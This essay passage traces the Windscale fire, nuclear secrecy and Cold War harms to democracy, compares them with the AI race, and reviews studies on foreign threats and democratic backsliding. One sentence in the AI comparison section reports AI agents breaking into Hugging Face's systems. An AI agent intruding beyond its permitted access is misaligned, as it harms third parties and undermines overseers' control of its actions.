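British scientists had worked on the wartime Manhattan Project, but a 1946 American law cut them off from its results. Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway. William Penney, who led the weapons work, called building one the test of a first-class power, so prestige was a motive as well as fear of the Soviet Union.

The bomb needed plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a running reactor. Engineers built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast. Each was a stack of about 2,000 tonnes of graphite with 3,440 horizontal channels, which held uranium rods in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air left through a chimney about 120 metres tall. American plutonium reactors used water, but Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge, chose air because he expected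 it to cut costs by 40 per cent and save time. He and his colleagues also thought it was safer, because a water-cooled reactor of that kind could run out of control if it lost its water.

But hot uranium burns in air, and the chimney would carry the smoke over the countryside. Terence Price, a young physicist at Harwell, the atomic research laboratory, calculated what a fire might release. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, returned from a trip to America convinced that the piles needed filters. By then the chimneys were partly built, so the filters had to go at the top, and Hinton's office called them "Cockcroft's follies". Cockcroft was right about the filters, but his reason was mistaken, because the radioactive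 dust that had alarmed him at an American reactor turned out to have come from a nearby chemical plant.

Graphite caused a less familiar problem. Neutrons knock its carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape as a sudden burst of heat. In 1952 both piles heated up unexpectedly while they were shut down. Closing them permanently would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years. The operators instead began periodic "Wigner releases", named after the physicist who had discovered the effect, in which they heated the graphite so that the atoms slipped back into place and gave up their energy gradually. No two releases went the same way, and the energy became harder to drive out. Even so, the interval between releases rose from 20,000 to 40,000 megawatt-hours of operation.

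Winston Churchill announced in March 1955 that Britain would build a hydrogen bomb. The Americans and Russians were soon discussing a ban on nuclear tests that might start in 1958, so Britain sped up its work to test its bomb first. The weapon needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, and there was no time to build a new reactor to make it. The British instead made it in their existing reactors, known as piles, by irradiating rods of lithium and magnesium. Both metals burn easily. Engineers enlarged the rods to get more tritium, and the version they introduced in December 1956 was twice as thick as the first and had no outer can.

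### The fire of October 1957

On 7 October 1957 the operators of Pile 1 began a Wigner release, the ninth on that pile. The next morning the core seemed to be cooling too soon, so they heated it again. They had 66 thermometers in the graphite and 20 in the fuel, but most were better placed for normal running than for a release. The assistant manager had once asked for enough thermometers to cover the whole core but had not received them. The operators also had no proper manual. Their written guidance was a memo of fewer than 100 words, according to David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist whose book is described in Nuclear Engineering International.

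The second heating probably split a fuel can, and the uranium inside burned unnoticed for about two days. On 10 October instruments detected radioactivity in the chimney. Workers opened a plug in the face of the reactor and saw fuel glowing red. They pushed out undamaged fuel to make a firebreak, but the burning cans had warped and were stuck. Carbon dioxide had little effect on the fire. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, feared that the concrete shield around the core would collapse. On the morning of 11 October he had water pumped in, although this risked an explosion. The fire died down only after he also shut off the air.

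The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024). Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and the main danger was to children who drank local milk. Officials banned distribution of the milk, for about six weeks in the worst-affected area, and had about three million litres poured down drains. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sixty two years on* credits Cockcroft's filters with preventing a catastrophe.

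Scientists later estimated that the iodine might cause about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, around eight of them in Cumbria. McNally and colleagues studied thyroid cancer among people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. Of the 4,709 born in the more contaminated areas, five developed the disease between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of the county. With so few cases, an increase of up to about 50% remains possible, but a large local epidemic is very unlikely.

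### How far haste was to blame

Penney led the official inquiry, although his own weapons programme used Windscale's plutonium. His committee's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* drew on 73 technical exhibits and interviews with 37 people. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly. The fire most likely began in a can of uranium, but the committee could not rule out one of the lithium-magnesium rods. The difference matters because the pile needed uranium in any case but held the rods only for the hydrogen bomb. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, reviewed the papers three decades later and could not settle the question either.

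Poor design allowed a fire to spread and its smoke to escape. Haste and lack of money influenced that design, but so did a sincere belief that air was a safer coolant than water. Ignorance about graphite made releases of its stored energy dangerous. The American secrecy law was partly to blame for that ignorance, because it kept useful data from an ally. But the British also had warnings. In 1948 Edward Teller, an American bomb physicist, told them that such a release might ignite fuel, and they judged the risk to be small.

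Haste probably did the most harm after 1952, when the piles had already behaved strangely. Without a deadline, managers could have closed one pile long enough to study its graphite, fit more thermometers and write a manual. Instead, they kept both running and learned as they went. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a similar trade-off between safety and speed, although the hurried pile programme also paid for filters that many of its engineers thought useless.

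Britain achieved the goals it had rushed to meet. It tested its first true hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, about a year before a pause in testing began, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons technology with Britain again. A government that judged only by results might decide the risk had been worth taking.

### The report that Macmillan withheld

On the day of the hydrogen bomb test, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information" about the Windscale fire (Hansard, 1957). He published a less technical account by Penney's committee, with independent medical experts' comments on the health precautions. But he kept the full report secret, although the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, wanted to publish it.

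Macmillan feared that the report would shake public confidence in the Authority and help American opponents of nuclear cooperation. His private secretary had suggested he need not read it. Arnold told Barnaby (1998, *No stranger to fall-out*) that she later found Macmillan's copy in the Downing Street files, with notes in red on every page.

The published version described the physical cause fairly, but it played down the failures of organisation that Penney had criticised. In his introduction, Macmillan blamed poor instruments and misjudgements by unnamed staff. Arnold thought this very unfair to people who had shown great courage in an accident that was likely to happen sooner or later. A well-known man she would not name pressed her to cut that criticism from her book.

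Secrecy also kept lessons from people who needed them. Hinton had built the piles and now ran an electricity industry that was ordering nuclear power stations, but even he could not see the report, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When a Member of Parliament asked for an independent committee to investigate future accidents, Macmillan replied that everyone who really understood the subject worked for the Authority in one way or another. Every member of Penney's committee also had ties to the Authority. The only people able to judge the experts were their colleagues, which was an awkward form of Dahl's problem of rule by experts.

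Even so, Britain's democratic institutions limited the damage. Newspapers covered the Windscale fire, farmers received compensation, and in 1960 a new inspectorate outside the Atomic Energy Authority began to license nuclear plants. But the government did not release Penney's report on the fire until 1988, about thirty years after he wrote it.

The Soviet Union had a worse accident less than two weeks before the fire at Windscale. A tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, its plutonium complex in the Urals, and officials moved 10,000 people out of the area. *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017) reports that they did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989. In its early years, Mayak had also poured waste into the Techa river while villagers downstream were drinking the water. The Soviet government had adopted radiation safety rules for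 the plant in 1948, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. But the country had no opposition party, independent court or free newspaper that could make the government follow them. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, told Western readers about the explosion in 1976, but the CIA had known of it for years and had also kept quiet.

### Secrecy and the scientists in America

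In 1945 the US Army backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Scientists from the bomb project campaigned against it in public and won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which reported to Congress. Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that early drafts of the act would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. During the debate, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the final law was much stricter.

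The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel for energy. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies a document, but restricted data was secret from the start unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The law's wording could cover even an idea that a private citizen worked out from public sources. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

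The law addressed a real threat, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given the Soviet Union detailed bomb designs during the war. But secrecy also kept voters out of a major decision. In late 1949 a small group of officials and scientists debated whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The public learned of the debate mainly because a senator accidentally revealed it on television, and President Truman announced his decision in January 1950.

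Scientists who dissented also risked being investigated for disloyalty. In 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees. By one common estimate, the government had dismissed about 2,700 people by 1956, and some 12,000 had resigned. Most of them had nothing to do with atomic weapons, so anti-communism explains more of this than the nuclear race does, but physicists attracted special suspicion. A congressional committee called Edward Condon, who headed the government's standards laboratory, one of the weakest links in atomic security. The committee produced no evidence that he was disloyal, and officials cleared him several times, but he faced new inquiries after he moved to private industry.

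J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, lost his security clearance partly because of the nuclear race. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and the charges included his opposition to the bomb. At the hearing the next spring, his lawyers could not see much of the evidence, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) listened to his conversations with them. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his attitude to the bomb disturbed the majority.

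When the commission upheld the decision against Oppenheimer, it cited his character and his communist friends instead of his advice. He had given the government real grounds for concern by lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known about the lie for years and had kept trusting him while his advice was welcome. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that opposing a weapon might end their careers.

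### Radiation experiments and uranium mines

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all of them without their consent. To set safe limits for the programme's workers, they used the patients as test subjects to learn how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium.

President Bill Clinton set up an advisory committee on human radiation experiments in 1994. In its 1995 final report, the committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer and probably harmed nobody physically, but many subjects did not know what was happening. For example, boys at a Massachusetts institution for children with learning disabilities ate breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers after joining what staff called a science club.

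The committee also found that officials had sometimes kept experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits rather than to protect the country. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission gave those reasons explicitly. Some of the experiments can't be blamed on the nuclear race, because doctors of the time often used patients in ordinary medical research without their consent and published the results.

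The nuclear race was the only reason for a test at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington state. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet bomb test, the plant deliberately released around 8,000 curies of iodine-131 so that the air force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium production. That is about 300 terabecquerels, a sixth of the amount the Windscale fire released. Local people did not learn of the test until 1986.

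Uranium mining killed more Americans than any of these experiments. Government doctors knew by the early 1950s that radioactive gas in the mines was dangerous and that ventilation would reduce it. The Atomic Energy Commission bought the uranium but said it had no authority over health in the mines, and the miners received little warning. The advisory committee concluded that several hundred had died of lung cancer as a result. The victims had little political power, and many were Navajo. Ventilation was cheap and well understood, so the mines are better evidence than Windscale that a government in a race will neglect safety.

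### The power to launch

After 1945, Truman insisted that only the president could order the use of atomic weapons, because he wanted civilian control over the decision rather than leaving it to generals. Missiles later cut the time available for a decision to minutes. The president can now order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. In 2017 a Senate committee held the first hearing on this power in four decades, but Congress left the power unchanged.

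In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Voters did not know that people they had never elected might start a nuclear war. Because nuclear weapons were faster and more dangerous than earlier weapons, the decision to go to war had moved from Congress to the president, and then in some circumstances to officers.

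### Why America did not become a garrison state

Lasswell's fear that permanent danger would put soldiers in charge did not come true. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg attributes this to Americans' long-standing distrust of central government and a constitution that gives opponents many chances to block a policy, which together limited what the state could demand for the Cold War. Truman wanted military training for every young man, and Congress refused. Planners wanted industry to move away from likely targets, but could do little more than encourage it. Businesses and their allies in Congress resisted economic planning, and private companies came to build most of the weapons. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output in 1953 to around 5 per cent by the late 1970s, and conscription ended in 1973.

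Friedberg thinks these limits also helped America to win, because the Soviet state eventually exhausted its economy by taking so much from it. If he is right, a democracy can compete for decades without copying its rival. However, his evidence is mainly about taxes, conscription and control of industry, and a government can limit all three and still keep dangerous secrets. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than a large army, so resistance to high taxes and conscription may even have increased dependence on the weapons that Congress controlled least.

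Rivalry also brought some lasting benefits. Supporters of federal aid to education had been losing in Congress for years when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch gave them an argument that conservatives found hard to resist. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. It also required students who received the money to swear that they did not support subversive organisations. Several universities refused to take part, and Congress repealed that requirement in 1962.

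The historian Mary Dudziak makes a similar case about race in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). When the Supreme Court considered segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Justice Department quoted the secretary of state to argue that discrimination was damaging American foreign policy. After the court ruled against segregation in 1954, the government's Voice of America radio quickly broadcast the news abroad in dozens of languages. But Dudziak also argues that the government's concern for its image favoured visible legal victories over slower work on poverty and housing. The government also took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport, partly because he criticised American racism while abroad. The pressure came from competition for the loyalty of other countries, many of them newly independent, and would have existed without hydrogen bombs.

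### Which harms lasted

| Harm | Main cause | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Born-secret information | The nuclear race and fear of spies | Congress opened nuclear power to companies in 1954, but the rule remains |
| Loyalty dismissals | Anti-communism | Supreme Court rulings in 1956 and 1959 limited them |
| Oppenheimer's exclusion | Both | The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death |
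| Experiments without consent | The race and the medical habits of the time | Congress passed a law to protect research subjects in 1974, after a scandal over syphilis research |
| An agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear energy | The race and hopes of cheap power | Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 |
| One person's power to launch | The speed of the weapons | It remains |

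The harms that came from the weapon itself have outlasted those that depended most on the political mood, which faded as the mood changed. They have lasted because a bomb design is still dangerous in the wrong hands and a missile still takes about half an hour to arrive. But a rule can last without being necessary. In 1979 the government used the born-secret rule to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources and interviews. Officials gave up after six months, when other publications printed similar material.

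Congress recovered much of its power in the 1970s, after Vietnam and Watergate. It strengthened the Freedom of Information Act in 1974 so that judges could examine classified documents themselves, and created permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. American democracy therefore repaired much of the damage while the contest with the Soviet Union continued, but the repairs took a generation and came too late for many of the miners and patients.

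### How far AI resembles the bomb

Several features of the Windscale fire could recur with AI. The managers depended on a reactor they only partly understood, and kept it running after it had behaved strangely. The prospect of a test ban, meant to reduce danger, gave them a reason to hurry, and AI developers who expect a pause might rush too. A leader may also hide an accident to reassure an ally or investor, rather than to keep information from an enemy.

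Private companies own the leading AI models, whereas the 1946 Act made the American government the sole owner of the material for bombs, and nearly all of Britain's nuclear experts worked for one public body. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR, an outside organisation, could investigate, while Penney had to investigate his own colleagues. A scientist who falls out with one AI company can also join another, but Oppenheimer had no other bomb programme to advise. However, private owners have their own reasons for secrecy, and the government can't impose safety rules on them as easily as it could on a state laboratory.

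Unlike Windscale, which served a weapons programme that wanted more plutonium and tritium, AI companies have customers who notice faults in the models and complain about them. Those customers are less likely to notice a rare and catastrophic fault before it does harm. Because AI has so many civilian uses, nuclear-style secrecy would also disrupt much more civilian work. A born-secret rule, which classifies information from the moment it is created, could cover medical research, business software and university teaching.

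The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on copying. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, and a plutonium plant is large enough for inspectors to find. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to guard AI models than they had to guard most nuclear physics. Secrecy about methods is less useful, however, because rivals can learn from published research and from the outputs of models already on sale.

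## Statistical evidence on foreign threats and democracy

Historians can show how the nuclear race affected particular miners, patients and scientists, but they can't rerun the Cold War without the bomb to see how American democracy would have turned out. Statistical researchers try to address this by comparing many countries. An ideal test would take many similar democracies, put half of them at random into a technology race with a dangerous rival, and follow the courts, legislatures and elections of both groups for decades. The assignment would need to be random because governments help to choose their own enemies. A president who already wants to weaken the courts may pick a quarrel abroad to justify it, and a researcher could easily mistake the quarrel for the cause.

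No dataset closely matches great-power competition over AI-driven science. Great powers have had only a few technology races, and few democracies took part in them. Those that did also opposed the same rival in ideology, diplomacy and conventional weapons, so researchers cannot separate the race's effect on democracy from that of the wider rivalry. Researchers have instead studied threats to territory, long rivalries, wars and warnings about China, which have affected enough countries or people to allow comparisons.

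### Threatened borders and long rivalries

Research on borders gives some of the best support for the idea that foreign danger weakens democracy. Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022), in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, estimated how much threat each democracy with a land border faced from its neighbours between 1946 and 2016. Nobody can observe this "latent" threat directly, so they inferred it with a statistical model that drew on earlier research into territorial conflict, and they allowed for the uncertainty in their estimates. Democracies under high threat failed at higher rates, even after the researchers accounted for other common causes of failure.

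Their explanation is that a country in danger gives its executive more authority and builds a large army to hold its land, and both make the leader stronger at home. The reverse also seems to happen. Countries that have settled a dispute with a neighbour by peacefully transferring territory have tended to demilitarise and become more democratic.

*Outside-In* (Gibler 2010) explains why a leader's opponents might allow this. A serious threat gives them strong reasons to support whoever is in power, even in countries that aren't democracies. The leader can use that support to reduce the number of veto players, the institutions whose consent a government needs before it can change policy.

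Much of this evidence applies poorly to the AI contest. The United States has no hostile land neighbour, and the contest isn't about land. A data centre can't seize the capital the way an army large enough to defend a border can, at least until AI systems control the armed forces. The findings may apply better to an American ally such as South Korea, which faces an enemy across a land border. Karreth and colleagues also counted only outright failures of democracy, so they could have missed the gradual weakening of courts and legislatures that critics of the AI race mainly expect.

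A strategic rivalry is a closer match, because it can last for decades without any fighting. In *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, Bak, Chávez and Rider (2020) compared countries and found more unrest, more challenges to the government and heavier reliance on repression in those with such rivalries. This contradicts the common belief that a foreign enemy brings a country together. They argue that a threat affects a government's supporters and opponents differently, and that a government with limited resources and an intolerant public turns to repression. The effects varied with the political system and how threatened people felt, so an average across many countries may not describe an old and wealthy democracy.

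Foreign threats can also increase repression in one way while reducing it in another. In *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023) used mediation analysis to study developing countries from 1980 to 2016. This method divides an effect into the part that works through a chosen intermediate step, here state capacity, and the part that doesn't. State capacity is a government's ability to do things such as collect taxes and enforce laws. Threats increased repression directly, because they gave leaders political cover to attack opponents. But threats also led governments to build more capable states, which repressed less.

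The United States already has a capable state, so it has less to gain from the second effect. Its courts and newspapers make open repression harder, but research on developing countries can't show how much they would offset the first effect.

### What happens to democracy after a war begins

If foreign enemies are what weakens democracy, the effect should be clearest in wars against them, since war is the most extreme form of rivalry between states. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, tested this on 135 armed conflicts since 1948. They count a conflict if at least one side is a government, the dispute is over territory or control of the government, and fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. Of these conflicts, 78 per cent were internal wars between a government and rebels.

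They used a stacked event study. For each conflict, they compared the participants with countries that stayed out of every conflict from five years before that one began until ten years after. They pooled the 135 comparisons and estimated the average gap in democracy scores in each year. They measured each country against its own starting point and against peaceful countries in the same region in the same year, so a permanently hostile neighbour or a regional wave of coups should not distort the result. To score democracy, they averaged five V-Dem indices, which cover elections, checks on government, equality, participation beyond voting, and the quality of public debate.

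In the year a conflict began, democracy was about 3 per cent lower than in countries at peace. The gap widened for eight years, although the median conflict lasted only three, and stood at 13 per cent after ten years. The average score across all countries in the data rose by 16 per cent over ten years, so much of the gap was progress that countries at war missed rather than a fall from their earlier scores. For example, if two countries started at 0.50 and the peaceful one rose to 0.58, a score 13 per cent lower would leave the country at war at about 0.50.

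Some institutions did get worse. Governments at war censored the media more and purged more judges. After ten years, freedom of association, which covers the right to form parties and civic groups, was about 20 per cent lower than in peaceful countries. In the year a conflict began, the chance that a country would suspend its constitution rose by 16 percentage points from the usual 5 per cent or so.

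Benmelech and Monteiro found no sign that less democratic countries were more likely to go to war. But democracy scores in the countries that did fight had been improving unusually fast beforehand, and might have slowed or fallen back even without a war. They reply that such a reversal would have to be more than twice as large as any gap they saw before the fighting. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the earlier gap built up over four years at most and the later one over more than ten. They also ran a better check, which excluded the countries whose scores had been changing fastest in either direction. The unusual improvement then disappeared, but the later decline stayed the same.

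It is harder to rule out that one crisis caused both the war and the decline. Suppose an army seizes power in March, suspends the constitution in April and faces a rebellion by June. Annual data can't show the order of these events, so the method might count the coup's damage as an effect of the war.

### Why the damage came from internal wars

Benmelech and Monteiro found that democracy was about 16 per cent lower after ten years in internal wars, but they found no decline in wars between states. This counts against the simple explanation that a foreign enemy makes leaders gather power and citizens accept it, since a war with another state involves an enemy, fear and an urgent need for weapons.

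They think leaders use war as an opportunity to weaken people who could remove them, and an internal war gives them more of those people to fight. The other patterns fit this explanation fairly well. Countries fighting their first war lost about 30 per cent, while those that had fought before had no measurable loss. Governments that won ended up nearly 40 per cent below the peaceful countries, while losing governments showed no decline. Internal wars did damage only in ethnically divided societies. The harm did not increase with a war's length or death toll, which would be strange if the demands of fighting were the cause.

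If the same is true of the AI contest, the danger depends less on how intense competition with China becomes than on whether leaders use it against opponents at home, as President Yoon tried to do with the threat from North Korea.

The data also bear on the argument that a democracy has to concentrate power to beat an authoritarian rival. Benmelech and Monteiro studied 274 cases in which a country took part in a conflict with a clear winner. Countries that became less democratic during the fighting were no more likely to win. Large changes toward or away from democracy were associated with a lower chance of victory, though losing may itself destabilize a government. A research race also differs from a war, since a government might gain more in a research race from secrecy or from directing scarce computing power to one project.

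These results provide little evidence about superpowers. To isolate the effect of each war, Benmelech and Monteiro left out any country that fought in another conflict during the same period of about fifteen years, which removed the countries that fight most often. The United States appears only twice in the sample, while Canada appears three times. Wars between states account for only about 30 of the 135 conflicts, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. The decline was also concentrated in democracies with weak states, and neither the United States nor its main allies fit that description.

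A deeper problem is that the comparison group counts a country in a tense rivalry as peaceful if the rivalry never turns into fighting. If the Cold War weakened some democracies that were not at war, their lower scores became part of the baseline for judging countries at war. The method could then miss the harm from rivalry altogether. So Karreth and colleagues could be right that a long threat from a neighbour weakens democracy, even if wars between states on average do not.

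### Whether a common enemy unites Americans

Public opinion seems to respond to danger more clearly than institutions do. In *Democracy as a Security Asset*, Merkel (2026) reviewed three decades of research for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that promotes democracy abroad. She found strong evidence that insecurity makes people more willing to support strong leaders and limits on civil liberties, and moderate evidence that threats gradually expand executive power.

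Some Americans hope that the contest with China will make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other. The columnist David Brooks predicted in 2019 that Americans would come together once they saw that they faced "a dangerous foreign foe". The usual evidence for this is that American politics became more partisan after the Soviet Union collapsed. A comparison of decades can't isolate the effect of the collapse, because around the same time Southern states moved to the Republicans, incomes became more unequal, Congress changed its rules in ways that rewarded party loyalty, and the news media split along party lines.

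In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Myrick looked for evidence that does not depend on comparing whole eras. In her first study, she collected what members of Congress had said about every country that ever caused a security crisis for the United States, and used text-analysis software to measure how differently the two parties spoke. The parties used to sound more alike during a crisis, but that pattern has disappeared, and many recent crises coincided with more partisan speech.

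Her second study used Gallup polls on presidential approval. Crises narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of the president, but only briefly, and elections and divisions among politicians explained far more of the gap. In the third study, an experiment with 2,500 American adults, reading intelligence reports about the threat from China did not make people any warmer towards the other party. Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes to China moved closer together when nonpartisan experts delivered the warning, but further apart when the same warning came from a partisan source.

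Researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Some read a warning about China from the Biden administration, some read the same warning from the Trump administration or from nonpartisan experts, and the rest read nothing. The researchers then asked about military spending, trade with China, scientific exchange with China, and financial support for strategic industries. Estimated support for a tougher policy rose in all 24 combinations of policy, messenger and party, including those where the warning came from the other party's president. This may be because both parties already regarded China as a threat by 2023.

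The gap between the parties narrowed significantly in only one of twelve comparisons, which could easily be chance. In that case, Biden's warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange more among Democrats than among Republicans. None of four measures of hostility between the parties fell. A different experiment did reduce that hostility by combining a much more vivid warning with the information that leaders of both parties agreed about China. Politicians seldom tell voters about such agreement during an election campaign.

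These results give little reason to expect that rivalry with China will reduce partisan hostility in the United States, but they are also somewhat reassuring. In Gibler's account, leaders gain power because their opponents rally behind them, and an opposition that distrusts the president is less likely to give up its own powers. However, according to Merkel, there is moderate to strong evidence that polarisation also makes people more tolerant of leaders who break democratic norms, and a president whose party controls Congress may not need the opposition's help to gain power.

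Neither China experiment tested whether people would accept emergency powers or a president who ignored the courts. In the 2023 experiment, however, a few sentences about China increased support for restricting scientific exchange. Politicians who want more secrecy in AI research could therefore find support among voters in both parties.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The case for beating China to advanced AI rests partly on the belief that AI helps authoritarian governments stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this belief for facial recognition. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them by place and date with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with AI firms. In one contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system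 that would cover at least 30 million people.

Local security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. This doesn't prove that unrest was the reason, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest, because people are less likely to demonstrate in a storm, and a storm should not otherwise affect a police department's plans to buy software. The estimates based on unrest that the weather helped to bring about were similar to the original ones, so the unrest probably caused the purchases. The argument would fail if weather affected purchases in some other way, such as by hurting the local economy, although the main result held after the researchers controlled for local government revenue.

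Beraja and colleagues then tested whether police purchases of AI reduced protest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favoured protest. It rose less where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, which suggests that police surveillance was responsible rather than local wealth or modernity. However, the evidence comes from news reports in a country that censors its media, and surveillance that frightens protesters might also frighten the people who report on them. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest.

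Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is an early and partial example of what Davidson fears, a government that depends on fewer people who could refuse an order.

The contracts also helped the firms. Within two years of its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. This may be because a firm can use what it learns from government police records to improve other products.

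A firm in a city with unrest might also gain from friendly officials, whichever public body signs the contract. To test for this, Beraja and colleagues compared security contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The security contracts led to more new software, and there was no sign that the two groups of firms had followed different trends beforehand. Firms with security contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

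Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, at least in this industry. This weakens the hope that authoritarian countries will fall behind because they are not free. It also somewhat supports the view that a Chinese lead would harm democracy elsewhere, since other governments can buy the exports. But China's own purchases followed domestic unrest rather than competition with America, so a slower race would not necessarily have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or its AI industry mainly on repression. They counted new products, most of which were small advances. Facial recognition also needs far less computing power than frontier models, for which China is short of chips.

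### How closely each study matches an AI race

None of these studies measures a technology race, and they differ in how much they can reveal about one.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Finding | Relevance to an AI contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karreth and colleagues | Democracies with land neighbours, 1946–2016 | Failure of democracy | More failures under high territorial threat | Low for the United States, higher for allies with hostile neighbours |
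| Bak and colleagues | Countries with and without strategic rivals | Unrest and repression | Rivalry increases both | Fairly high, because rivalry needs no war, but effects vary with the political system |
| Artabe and colleagues | Developing countries, 1980–2016 | Repression | Threats raise it directly and lower it through stronger states | Low, because the main competitors already have strong states |
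| Benmelech and Monteiro | 135 conflicts since 1948 | Average of five V-Dem indices | 13 per cent lower after ten years, but only because of internal wars | Low for superpowers, and peaceful rivals count as unaffected |
| Myrick | Speeches in Congress, Gallup polls and 2,500 American adults | Partisan division | Threats no longer reliably unite the parties | High for American opinion, but silent on courts and emergency powers |
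| The 2023 repeat of Myrick's experiment | 3,335 Democrats and Republicans | Policy views and hostility between parties | Both parties become tougher on China but no friendlier to each other | High for support for restricting science, with the same gap on courts |
| Beraja and colleagues | Chinese localities and AI firms, 2013–2020 | Unrest, police purchases and new software | Police AI reduces unrest, and the contracts increase innovation | High for the risks of authoritarian AI, low for the effects of racing |

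## Effects of the AI contest on democratic institutions since 2025

The most direct evidence of the AI contest's effects on democracy is what governments have done since 2025. American officials have tried to override state AI laws, agreed on safety promises with six companies without involving Congress, and punished one of those companies for limiting the military's use of its model. In each case it matters whether officials cited competition with China as their reason, whether they changed the law or only applied pressure, and who could stop them. Citing China doesn't prove that competition was the motive, because politicians can use it to win support for something they already wanted.

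### Overriding state AI laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so the states have written most of the rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large budget bill, and lobbyists supported it by warning about China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

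Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, called the country "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the government considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress can displace a state law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, but the order could only threaten states with lawsuits and lost funding.

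Colorado is the best evidence that the threats worked. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, four months before Trump's order, so some of the pressure was local.

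In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. Trump had dismissed the commission's Democratic members in March 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result of the commission's theory or the task force's work.

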